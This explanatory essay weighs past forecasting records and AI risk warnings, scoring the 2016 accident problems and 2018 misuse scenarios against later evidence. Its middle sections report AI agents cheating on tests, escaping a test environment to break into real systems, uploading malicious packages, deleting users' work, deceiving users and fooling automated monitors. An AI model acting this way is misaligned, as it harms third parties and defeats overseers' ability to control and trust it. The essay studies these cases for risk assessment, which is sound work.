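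| Scorer | Kurzweil's predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Diamandis, who repeated Kurzweil's claim | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% |
| A 2013 project | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About half |
| A 2020 follow-up | Made in 1999 about 2019 | About a quarter |
| Luu | The list that Diamandis cited | 7% |

The 86% includes 12 predictions that came true a year or two late. Without them it would be 78%, so lateness explains little of the gap between this figure and Luu's. Most of the gap must come from how generously the scorers read each prediction. The middle two results also count "weakly true" predictions as right. In those results, Kurzweil seems to have done worse the further ahead he looked.

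Luu took the names of futurists from Wikipedia to avoid choosing convenient examples. None did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. For comparison, Luu added some more accurate predictors from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft, whose forecasts had dates too vague to score but were remarkably accurate overall. The accurate predictors knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes, while the poor ones applied one big idea to everything and advertised their few successes. Luu admits that choosing the good predictors from memory may have biased this finding, though Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting is consistent with it.

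Holden Karnofsky rates futurists more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had the research group Arb score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, most of which were for at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%.

Those rates leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses. Asimov had 23 correct predictions, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous, so he would score 35% if all the ambiguous ones counted as wrong and 56% if they all counted as right. On technology alone, he scored 73%. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his other correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel.

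A commenter on Karnofsky's post also disputed two individual scores. Arb had marked Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years as wrong, although Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb's data collector explained that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, because the passage is about retired people moving to the Moon. The commenter also thought Arb had been too generous in marking Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft as correct, and Arb agreed to change it to ambiguous.

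Luu and Karnofsky therefore disagree less than the 7% and 47% figures suggest. They studied different people, and Luu excluded futurists whose predictions were too vague, while Arb often had to interpret vague predictions and assign them dates. Luu was also looking for methods that work, whereas Karnofsky wanted evidence that thoughtful people can sometimes foresee surprising things decades ahead.

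A third record can support both views. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made 100 forecasts in a 1967 book about the year 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurd failure), and about 45% averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the study, thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90–95% sure and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that they were overconfident but thinks 45% is a useful success rate for interesting predictions. A funder could reasonably take such people's ideas seriously and still halve their stated probabilities.

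A hit rate means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's review, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. For a marginal concern, the useful comparison is with what other people expected at the time. The AI forecasters did well on that measure because they gave higher probabilities than others did to progress that then happened.

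### Many successes from one insight

In the forecasting tournament, the specialists gave the mathematics result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in the specialists' favor. The ratios for the other three benchmarks were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better.

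But the results were not independent, because all four depended on whether AI in general would improve quickly. In the extreme case, the mathematics result, which was the least likely, would happen only if the other three did too. Each group's probability for all four would then equal its probability for the mathematics result, and the combined ratio would be only 3.7. The correct ratio is between 3.7 and 65, and probably much closer to 3.7.

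The same is true of the 2025 survey. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. Aschenbrenner's successes on computing, investment and electricity are also linked, because companies need more of all three to keep building larger models. Someone who grasped early that AI improves reliably with scale could have made most of these forecasts. That insight was valuable and most experts missed it, but the forecasts that follow from it should count as roughly one success.

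### What carries over to other subjects

Forecasters who do well on AI capabilities have often done worse on related questions. In the 2025 survey, forecasters did well on benchmarks but much worse on revenue and public opinion. Aschenbrenner predicted infrastructure well and politics poorly, which Dubach explains by saying that computing follows fairly regular trends, while politics depends on elections and coalitions. Muehlhauser read many old predictions for *Futurism's Track Record* and came away with a similar impression, that futurists were fairly good at saying what would become technically possible, often too optimistic about when, and hardly able to predict the long-term effects on society.

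Forecast accuracy varies even from one technology to another. The tournament forecasters who underestimated AI overestimated progress in climate technology. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who helped grade Kurzweil's predictions recalls that Kurzweil was generally much better on software than on hardware and biology. If the accurate predictors in Luu's review succeeded because they knew their subject deeply, they had no particular advantage in other subjects. Tetlock found that some people predict well outside their own field, but they do so by studying the evidence on each new question, so their opinion is worth less on a question they haven't studied.

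The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how much a good forecasting record could raise the chance that a person's concern is right. Suppose that one in five people who raise marginal concerns has unusually good judgement, and that 20% of those people's concerns prove right, compared with 5% for everyone else. A concern from someone with no record then has an 8% chance of being right. If the person has a record of AI forecasts that people with good judgement are four times as likely to have as others, the chance rises to 12.5%. If the successes in the record were independent and the ratio were 65 instead of four, the chance would be about 19%. No record could raise it above 20%, the rate assumed for people with good judgement.

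This assumes that people with good judgement about AI progress also have good judgement about the new concern. If they don't, the chance stays at 8%. Some of that judgement should carry over to the gradual loss of human influence, which depends partly on how fast AI can replace human work. But it also depends on how voters, companies and governments respond, and these forecasters have done poorly on such questions. Their record is relevant to AI welfare insofar as it bears on how soon AI will be able to do certain things, but it hardly bears on whether a system that can do them feels anything. Prioritising very large-scale future suffering also requires a view about how much the far future matters, which no forecast could show to be right.

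## What became of earlier concerns about AI

Instead of judging the people who raised concerns about AI, a sceptic can judge the concerns, using a prospective list like the conservation panel's.

Two documents together provide such a list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that could lead AI systems to cause accidents. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described 19 ways in which criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Each of the 24 entries gets one of four scores:

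- **Observed:** it has happened in real use or caused damage outside a test, much as the document described.
- **Partly observed:** something close to it has happened, or only researchers have managed it.
- **Not observed:** people have looked for it and found no clear case.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence can't show whether it has happened.

Several scores are close calls, and another assessor would probably change a few.

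### Five accident problems from 2016

Amodei and colleagues explained each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Observed | Agents deleting users' work, 2025–26 |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Observed | Cheating by leading models, 2026 |
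| Scalable oversight | Throw out someone's belongings because it can't ask about every item | Observed | Break-ins that automated checks missed, 2026 |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in a socket | Partly observed | Agent mining cryptocurrency in training, 2025 |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Observed | Hospital software misled by the pandemic, 2020 |

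Each of the five problems had some basis. By 2016, for example, programs had already learned to win video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues predicted that these problems would matter more as AI systems became more independent and worked in more complicated surroundings.

**Reward hacking**, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is the clearest success on the list. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, usually by operating software) cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

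Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of hacking exercises. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the file that held the answer. A warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

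Some of this cheating has done damage outside tests. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) calls it a high-profile case of reward hacking.

It is less clear that cheating gets worse as models improve. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. But CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. However, Anthropic says that reward hacking in training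 becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

More complicated surroundings seem to affect whether AI agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments in which about 20,000 agents could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with no earlier work on display, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one.

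**Side effects** are also easy to find. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 622 (17%) describe destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor. The complaints also don't measure how often agents do harm, since few people post about a task that went well.

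**Scalable oversight** is the problem of supervising a system when thorough checks are impractical. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests. The search found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, but missed a fourth. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic also tested some of its newer automated monitors on the incidents. They missed the worst one because Claude's written reasoning led them to treat the break-in as a simulation.

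**Safe exploration** concerns harmful actions a system tries while it is still learning. Around the end of 2025, researchers on an Alibaba project reported that an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. This is the kind of failure the concern describes, but it did little damage. Anthropic's large search included training records and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, which all happened during cybersecurity tests.

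**Distributional shift** occurs when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained on. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned doctors about sepsis, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the software was raising false alarms. The break-ins may be a more recent example, since Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

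*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems from the 2016 paper to a real case each. Someone who looks for a match will usually find one, so the cases show that the problems exist, but not how common they are. The paper mainly aimed to identify aspects of the cases that frameworks like the 2016 one don't adequately address.

### Nineteen misuse scenarios from 2018

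Brundage and colleagues considered technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They grouped their scenarios into digital, physical and political attacks.

| Scenario | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital* | | |
| Personalised scams and impersonation | Observed | Fake video call cost a company $25 million, 2024 |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Observed | AI-run spying campaign, 2025 |
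| More sophisticated automated hacking | Observed | The same campaign, 2025 |
| Crowds of human-like bots overwhelming a website | Unresolved | AI is hard to tell from simpler bots |
| Automating criminals' routine work | Observed | AI wrote an extortionist's ransom notes, 2025 |
| Choosing victims by wealth | Partly observed | AI set ransoms after the theft, 2025 |
| Poisoning AI that others use | Partly observed | Mostly researchers' demonstrations |
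| Copying a private model by querying it | Partly observed | Researchers recovered one layer, 2024 |
| *Physical* | | |
| Terrorists repurposing commercial AI systems | Partly observed | Drones, mostly with human pilots |
| Skilled attacks by unskilled people | Partly observed | Drones that home in on a target, but in soldiers' hands, 2024 |
| One person attacking with many drones | Partly observed | Small groups of drones in Ukraine, 2025 |
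| Swarms that coordinate themselves | Partly observed | The same, 2025 |
| Attacks far from the attacker, even without radio contact | Observed | Drones that strike despite jamming, 2024 |
| *Political* | | |
| Automated surveillance of dissent | Observed | Police system in Xinjiang, 2019 |
| Fake videos and recordings of leaders | Observed | Fake surrender speech, 2022 |
| Personalised disinformation for swing voters | Not observed | Little sign of it in the 2024 elections |
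| Finding and targeting influential people | Partly observed | AI-run fake accounts, 2025 |
| Flooding channels with noise | Partly observed | Automated Russian news sites, 2024 |
| Feeds adjusted to manipulate users | Unresolved | Outsiders can't inspect most feeds |

The best evidence is for digital attacks. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they cited a security conference survey in which 62% of respondents expected one within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith 2025, Fortune). The company blamed a Chinese state-backed group and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work against about 30 targets. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

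Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that people were still trying many of these things in 2026. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. It covers only attempts that used Claude and that Anthropic caught, so it can't show how common such misuse is. It also covers attempts at biological misuse, which is not among the 19 scenarios. Checking how an old list of scenarios turned out can identify false alarms, but it misses any dangers left off the list.

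The scores for physical attacks depend heavily on the war in Ukraine. Most of the scenarios involved terrorists or lone attackers, but armies were the first to make much use of the technology. Counting only attacks by civilians would probably lower these scores.

The result also depends heavily on when the scenarios are assessed. By February 2023, five years after publication, there were clear public cases of only about two of the 19 scenarios, automated surveillance and fake videos of leaders. By the end of 2026 there were clear public cases of seven. An assessor in 2023 could easily have called most of the list a false alarm. However, Brundage and colleagues used the five years to refer to what would be technically plausible, and they warned that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts".

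The scenarios are also hard to prove wrong, because none of them specifies how often an attack will happen or how much damage it will do, so a single good example is enough to confirm one. Brundage and colleagues also included four short stories, which were much more specific and proved less accurate. Two of them describe events that have not happened. In one, criminals use AI-discovered flaws to lock the phones and computers of tens of millions of people, who each pay €300. In the other, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside kills a finance minister in Berlin.

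In a third story, police detain a man after software flags him as a potential threat. This resembles what Human Rights Watch described in Xinjiang in 2019, where a police system flagged residents for investigation and some ended up in camps. The last story, about a personalised advert that infects an office worker's computer, would be hard to recognise if it came true.

### How many of the 24 came true

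Eleven of the 24 concerns (46%) score as observed, ten as partly observed and one as not observed. The other two are unresolved. If the 24 were a random sample of similar concerns, the true rate of observed concerns would probably be between 28% and 65% (the 95% interval). Resolving the last two could raise the observed rate to 54% at most.

The choice of document and scoring rule matters more than the sample size:

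| Way of counting | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 scenarios observed by February 2023 | About 2 of 19 | 11% |
| 2018 scenarios observed by December 2026 | 7 of 19 | 37% |
| All concerns observed by December 2026 | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| The same, giving each document equal weight | n/a | 58% |
| 2016 problems observed by December 2026 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| All concerns at least partly observed | 21 of 24 | 88% |

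The 95% interval is also too narrow, because the entries aren't independent. A single spying campaign accounts for two of the observed scenarios, and the war in Ukraine supplied most of the evidence for physical attacks. The two documents share two authors, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt.

A larger problem is that hindsight influenced the choice of documents. Amodei et al. and Brundage et al. wrote their lists in advance, but nobody in 2018 picked these two lists to score later. People still read them partly because their concerns proved well founded. A 1990s list of the Extropians' concerns about nanotechnology would have scored much lower. A fairer test would take a random sample of papers about AI risk from a given year and score every concern in them.

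These concerns were also more likely to be vindicated than most marginal ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it covers problems chosen because researchers could already study them. Few experts had examined these problems and rejected them. The 46% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a concern that has only a speculative mechanism or that most experts have considered and dismissed.

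### Two alarms that did less well

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. At that point it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of harm, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the model in August, and misuse remained rare after the full version came out. The concern was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was correct, though early, about models that write convincing text, since criminals now use much better ones for fraud. OpenAI's defenders can add that holding back a model for nine months had few downsides and gave researchers practice for more dangerous releases.

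The fears about the 2024 elections were more widespread. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk over the next two years, and many commentators expected a flood of AI-generated fakes. Some fakes did appear, including calls to voters shortly before New Hampshire's primary in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote.

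The feared surge of AI-generated election misinformation did not arrive in 2024. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election-related uses of AI from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

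These figures are incomplete because fact-checkers see only some of what circulates, and private messages are especially hard to study. But the figures are still good evidence against a flood of fakes, which should have been easy to notice. Somebody did fake a politician's voice that year, as predicted, so whether "AI will disrupt elections" was right depends on which of the two predictions a person had in mind.

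Counting GPT-2 and the elections as failures would lower the observed rate from 46% to 42%. But they are discussed here because they failed, so including them would bias the rate downwards.

### Three claims inside "AI risk was vindicated"

People who say that concerns about AI risk were vindicated may mean that AI has become very capable, that AI models misbehave in the ways researchers predicted, or that misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what its makers or users intended) will cause a catastrophe. There is strong evidence for the first two claims, but not for the third.

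Few people still dispute that AI has become very capable. By August 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for the company's best tests of whether they could automate AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for the risk of automated AI research.

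Reward hacking weakens some of this evidence, because it means test scores can exaggerate what models can do. In Kouremetis's audit, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The view that advanced AI was a distant fantasy is still wrong, because the same models can now spend a day breaking into real companies.

**Predicted misbehaviour.** The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents shows how far the misbehaviour can go. Testers gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but they had set up the test wrongly and it did. The model then did the following:

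1. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address.
2. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software.
3. It uploaded three versions of a malicious program, which 15 outside systems installed.
4. It used passwords leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

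The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested whether that belief explained its behaviour by rerunning the model from different points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

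In a UK government test that deliberately gave it internet access, the same model also took actions beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A sceptic can fairly reply that these failures were limited. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, it found no sign that the models had goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the PyPI incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its two successors did so about 30% of the time.

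Other cases do involve deception. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online during the UK tests. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which combined overstepping limits with deception. METR chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs, but they show that some models conceal what they are doing.

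The claim that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe is much more widely accepted than it was in 2015, but it remains unresolved. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that year. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

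The median researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, the same as in a smaller survey in 2016, although researchers and companies had begun to discuss the danger far more in the seven years between. A different estimate would only have shown a change in what researchers believe, and most of them have no record of predicting catastrophes.

Anthropic and its reviewers disagree more about how well anyone can measure the risk than about how high it is. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.

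Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

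If the models built so far could not have caused a catastrophe, the absence of one is weak evidence about what more capable models will do.

The misbehaviour seen so far is also weaker evidence for a catastrophe than it may seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2016 gave a 5% chance that misaligned AI would eventually cause a catastrophe. They thought leading models were 95% likely to be cheating by 2026 if a catastrophe was coming, and 70% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the models cheat should raise their estimate of a catastrophe to only about 7%. If they had thought cheating was just 20% likely without a coming catastrophe, their estimate should rise to 20%.

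People who worry about catastrophe tend to see current failures as early versions of a much worse one, and expect them to become more dangerous as models grow more powerful. Their critics see ordinary engineering faults, which companies find and reduce as they do in other products. Both sides expected some misbehaviour by now, so its appearance can't settle the argument. A better test would be whether serious failures become rarer as models become more capable. The improvement from 80% to 30% favours the critics, but Anthropic is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.

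## When a low chance still justifies investment

Most houses never burn down, but it is still sensible to insure them. Similarly, a funder can think a marginal concern is probably wrong and have good reason to spend money on it. The decision depends on the base rate and also on how bad the harm would be, how much early work would reduce it, and what that work would cost. A simple rule combines them:

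invest if p × q × B > C

- **p** is the chance that the concern is right.
- **q** is the share of the harm that early work would avert and later work would not.
- **B** is the harm at stake, in the same units as the cost.
- **C** is the cost, including whatever good the money would have done elsewhere.

The counts of past warnings help estimate p, and they suggest starting below 10% for a concern that no independent expert has screened. They provide almost no information about q, which can be tiny even when a warning is correct. Suppose that in 2027 a researcher finds a way to prevent a harm that would not begin until 2035, but someone else would have found the same method in 2029. The researcher was right and did good work, but q is close to zero.

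### Twenty concerns at 5% each

Suppose a funder spends $10 million on each of 20 marginal concerns. Each concern has a 5% chance of being right. If it is right, the problem it describes would cause $10 billion of harm, and early work would avert 10% of that. The expected benefit of funding each concern is 0.05 × 0.10 × $10 billion, or $50 million. Funding all 20 costs $200 million and has an expected benefit of $1 billion.

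On average, 19 of the 20 concerns will be false alarms. If they are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all 20 will be false alarms. A critic could then say the $200 million was wasted, even though the decision to spend it was sound. AI-related concerns are not independent, because several depend on AI continuing to improve quickly. If all 20 were right or wrong together, the chance of achieving nothing would rise to 95%, but the expected benefit would stay the same.

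The answer changes if early work is less useful:

| q | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $200 million | $5.00 |
| 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $1.00 |
| 1% | $100 million | $200 million | $0.50 |

When q falls from 10% to 1%, the portfolio goes from an excellent investment to a poor one, even though just as many of the concerns are right. A tenfold fall in p would have the same effect, but funders have at least some evidence about p.

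### Dismissing everything

A low base rate alone doesn't justify dismissing every marginal concern. Suppose three people each judge the same 10,000 warnings, of which ten are true. Missing a true warning costs $1 billion. Investigating a warning costs $1 million and prevents the harm if the warning is true.

| Policy | Correct verdicts | True warnings caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every warning | 99.9% | 0 of 10 | $10 billion |
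| Believe every warning | 0.1% | 10 of 10 | $10 billion |
| Judge each case, with 200 false alarms | 98.0% | 8 of 10 | $2.2 billion |

The person who dismisses every warning is the most accurate of the three, but is no more useful than the person who believes every warning. Only the third person saves money, because they can tell some true warnings from false ones.

Institutions may reward people who dismiss every warning over people who judge each one carefully. Over 100 warnings, someone who dismisses them all has about a 90% chance of a perfect record, while a careful judge will probably raise a couple of false alarms. An employer who promotes people for accuracy will gradually fill the senior posts with people who dismiss everything. Their agreement is poor evidence, because ten people who dismiss a warning without examining it know no more about it than one.

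The sceptic's remark that people always panic about new technology has the same limitation. It may be a good reason to start with a low p, but someone who has already done so shouldn't lower p again because an expert makes the remark, unless the expert has also looked at the particular warning.

### Betting a little at a time

Some funders expect most of their grants to fail. Open Philanthropy described this approach, which it calls hits-based giving, in a 2016 essay. The organization was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the rare successes were large enough. It would value a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

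The essay's evidence comes from famous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill. According to a footnote, this may be survivorship bias, since nobody knows how many similar projects failed, but the examples do not come from a huge pool. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out how many failed.

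The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, includes some of its own disappointments in *Hits-Based Giving*. Its grants for genetically altering mosquitoes advanced the science but have not yet saved lives from malaria. After COVID-19 it funded advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed money. These admissions are useful, but they don't establish a success rate.

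A funder can avoid some of the failures by starting small. Suppose a full programme on some concern would cost $100 million and, if the concern is right, avert $1 billion of harm. At a p of 5% the expected benefit is only $50 million, so the funder should refuse. But suppose also that a $2 million pilot study would give a positive result for 80% of true concerns and 10% of false ones:

1. The chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%.
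2. After a positive result, the chance that the concern is right is 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%.
3. The full programme would then be worth about $296 million on average, so the funder should pay for it. After a negative result the funder should stop.
4. Averaged over both results, the plan gains $26.5 million before the cost of the pilot and $24.5 million after it.

The $24.5 million gain comes entirely from being able to change course, and economists call it the value of information. It depends on how informative the test is and how long the result takes. If true and false concerns were equally likely to produce a positive result, the pilot would waste $2 million. If waiting for the result halved the harm that the programme could avert, the gain would shrink to $4.5 million.

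Small grants can also help funders learn what there is to fund. Open Philanthropy found that its willingness to provide money strongly affected which opportunities it came across, and it sometimes makes grants for this reason. But these grants also create jobs for people who then have an interest in the concern continuing.

A funder should write down in advance what result would end the funding. Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track those forecasts, and it won't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. A stopping rule should depend on the evidence for the danger, because a research group can publish papers, hold conferences and meet every target in its contract while that evidence gets weaker.

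### When the stakes are astronomical

Under the investment rule, a large enough B justifies investment however small p and q are. Matthews objected in 2015 to a similar argument that used Bostrom's figure of 10^54 future life-years. If a donation had one chance in 10^40 of securing that future, it would be worth 10^14 life-years on average, or more than a trillion human lifetimes. Almost anyone could invent a story that gives their own project such a chance.

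Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. The victim doesn't believe it, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that the promise is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet.

The simplest defence is to ignore any chance below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This works against the mugger, but it also ignores small chances that can add up. On a short drive, the chance that a seat belt will save someone's life is well below one in a million, yet it makes sense to wear one on every drive. Any cutoff is also arbitrary.

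A better reply is that larger promises are less credible. A claim that $10 will feed a family for a day is easier to believe than a claim that it will feed a billion families. If a promise is a million times as large but also a million times less likely to be true, its expected value stays the same. Defenders of astronomical stakes answer that nobody has shown that credibility must fall that fast, and that Bostrom's figure is based on physics, not a stranger's word.

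It is also hard to know whether a tiny influence on the far future would be good or bad. A grant that has one chance in a billion of preventing a catastrophe may have a similar chance of causing one, perhaps by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Without evidence that the good effect is more likely, the expected benefit and harm roughly cancel, however large B is.

When several projects protect the same future, the size of that future doesn't help us choose between them. Suppose $10 million spent on preventing pandemics would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the same sum spent on a marginal concern would cut it by one in a billion. The pandemic work is a thousand times better whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10^54. If B is vast, both projects can still come out ahead of malaria nets, which was much of what bothered Matthews.

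The objection can apply even to a concern with a 5% chance of being right, because the rule multiplies p by q, and a $1 million grant towards a worldwide problem could easily have a q of one in a billion. Of today's three concerns, the one about very large-scale future suffering is the most vulnerable to the objection, because its supporters rely heavily on the size of B.

Large estimates also tend to be too high, because funders choose the projects that look best. Suppose 20 projects are each worth $1 million, and a funder's estimates are ten times too high for half of them and ten times too low for the rest. The ten that look best will seem to be worth $10 million each. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work. It also asks how much damage a project would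 do if it were badly misguided, and looks for projects whose worst plausible case is acceptable.

### What the swine flu programme cost

The 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. One soldier had died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and tests suggested that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. According to Hansen and Tickner, the virus resembled the strain that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and every previous new flu strain had been followed by a major epidemic.

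President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for a vaccination programme. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. By the investment rule, the programme was worth its budget if the chance of a similar pandemic (p) multiplied by the share of the harm that vaccination would avert (q) was above 3.5%. If vaccination would avert half the harm, a 7% chance of such a pandemic was enough.

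The true cost was higher. The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, the states spent about $24 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. At that cost, the chance of a pandemic would have had to be about 12% to justify the campaign.

The vaccine also harmed people. By mid-December, health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. That implies 400–450 extra cases among the 40–45 million people vaccinated. If 3–10% of those patients died, which is the usual range, the vaccine killed 12 to 45 people. A pandemic like the one in 1968 would have killed far more, but no pandemic occurred.

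Some losses don't appear in the accounts. Hansen and Tickner mention that the campaign diverted resources from other potentially serious health risks. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a lasting loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccination. A funder should include these losses in C, because people may ignore the next warning even if it is true.

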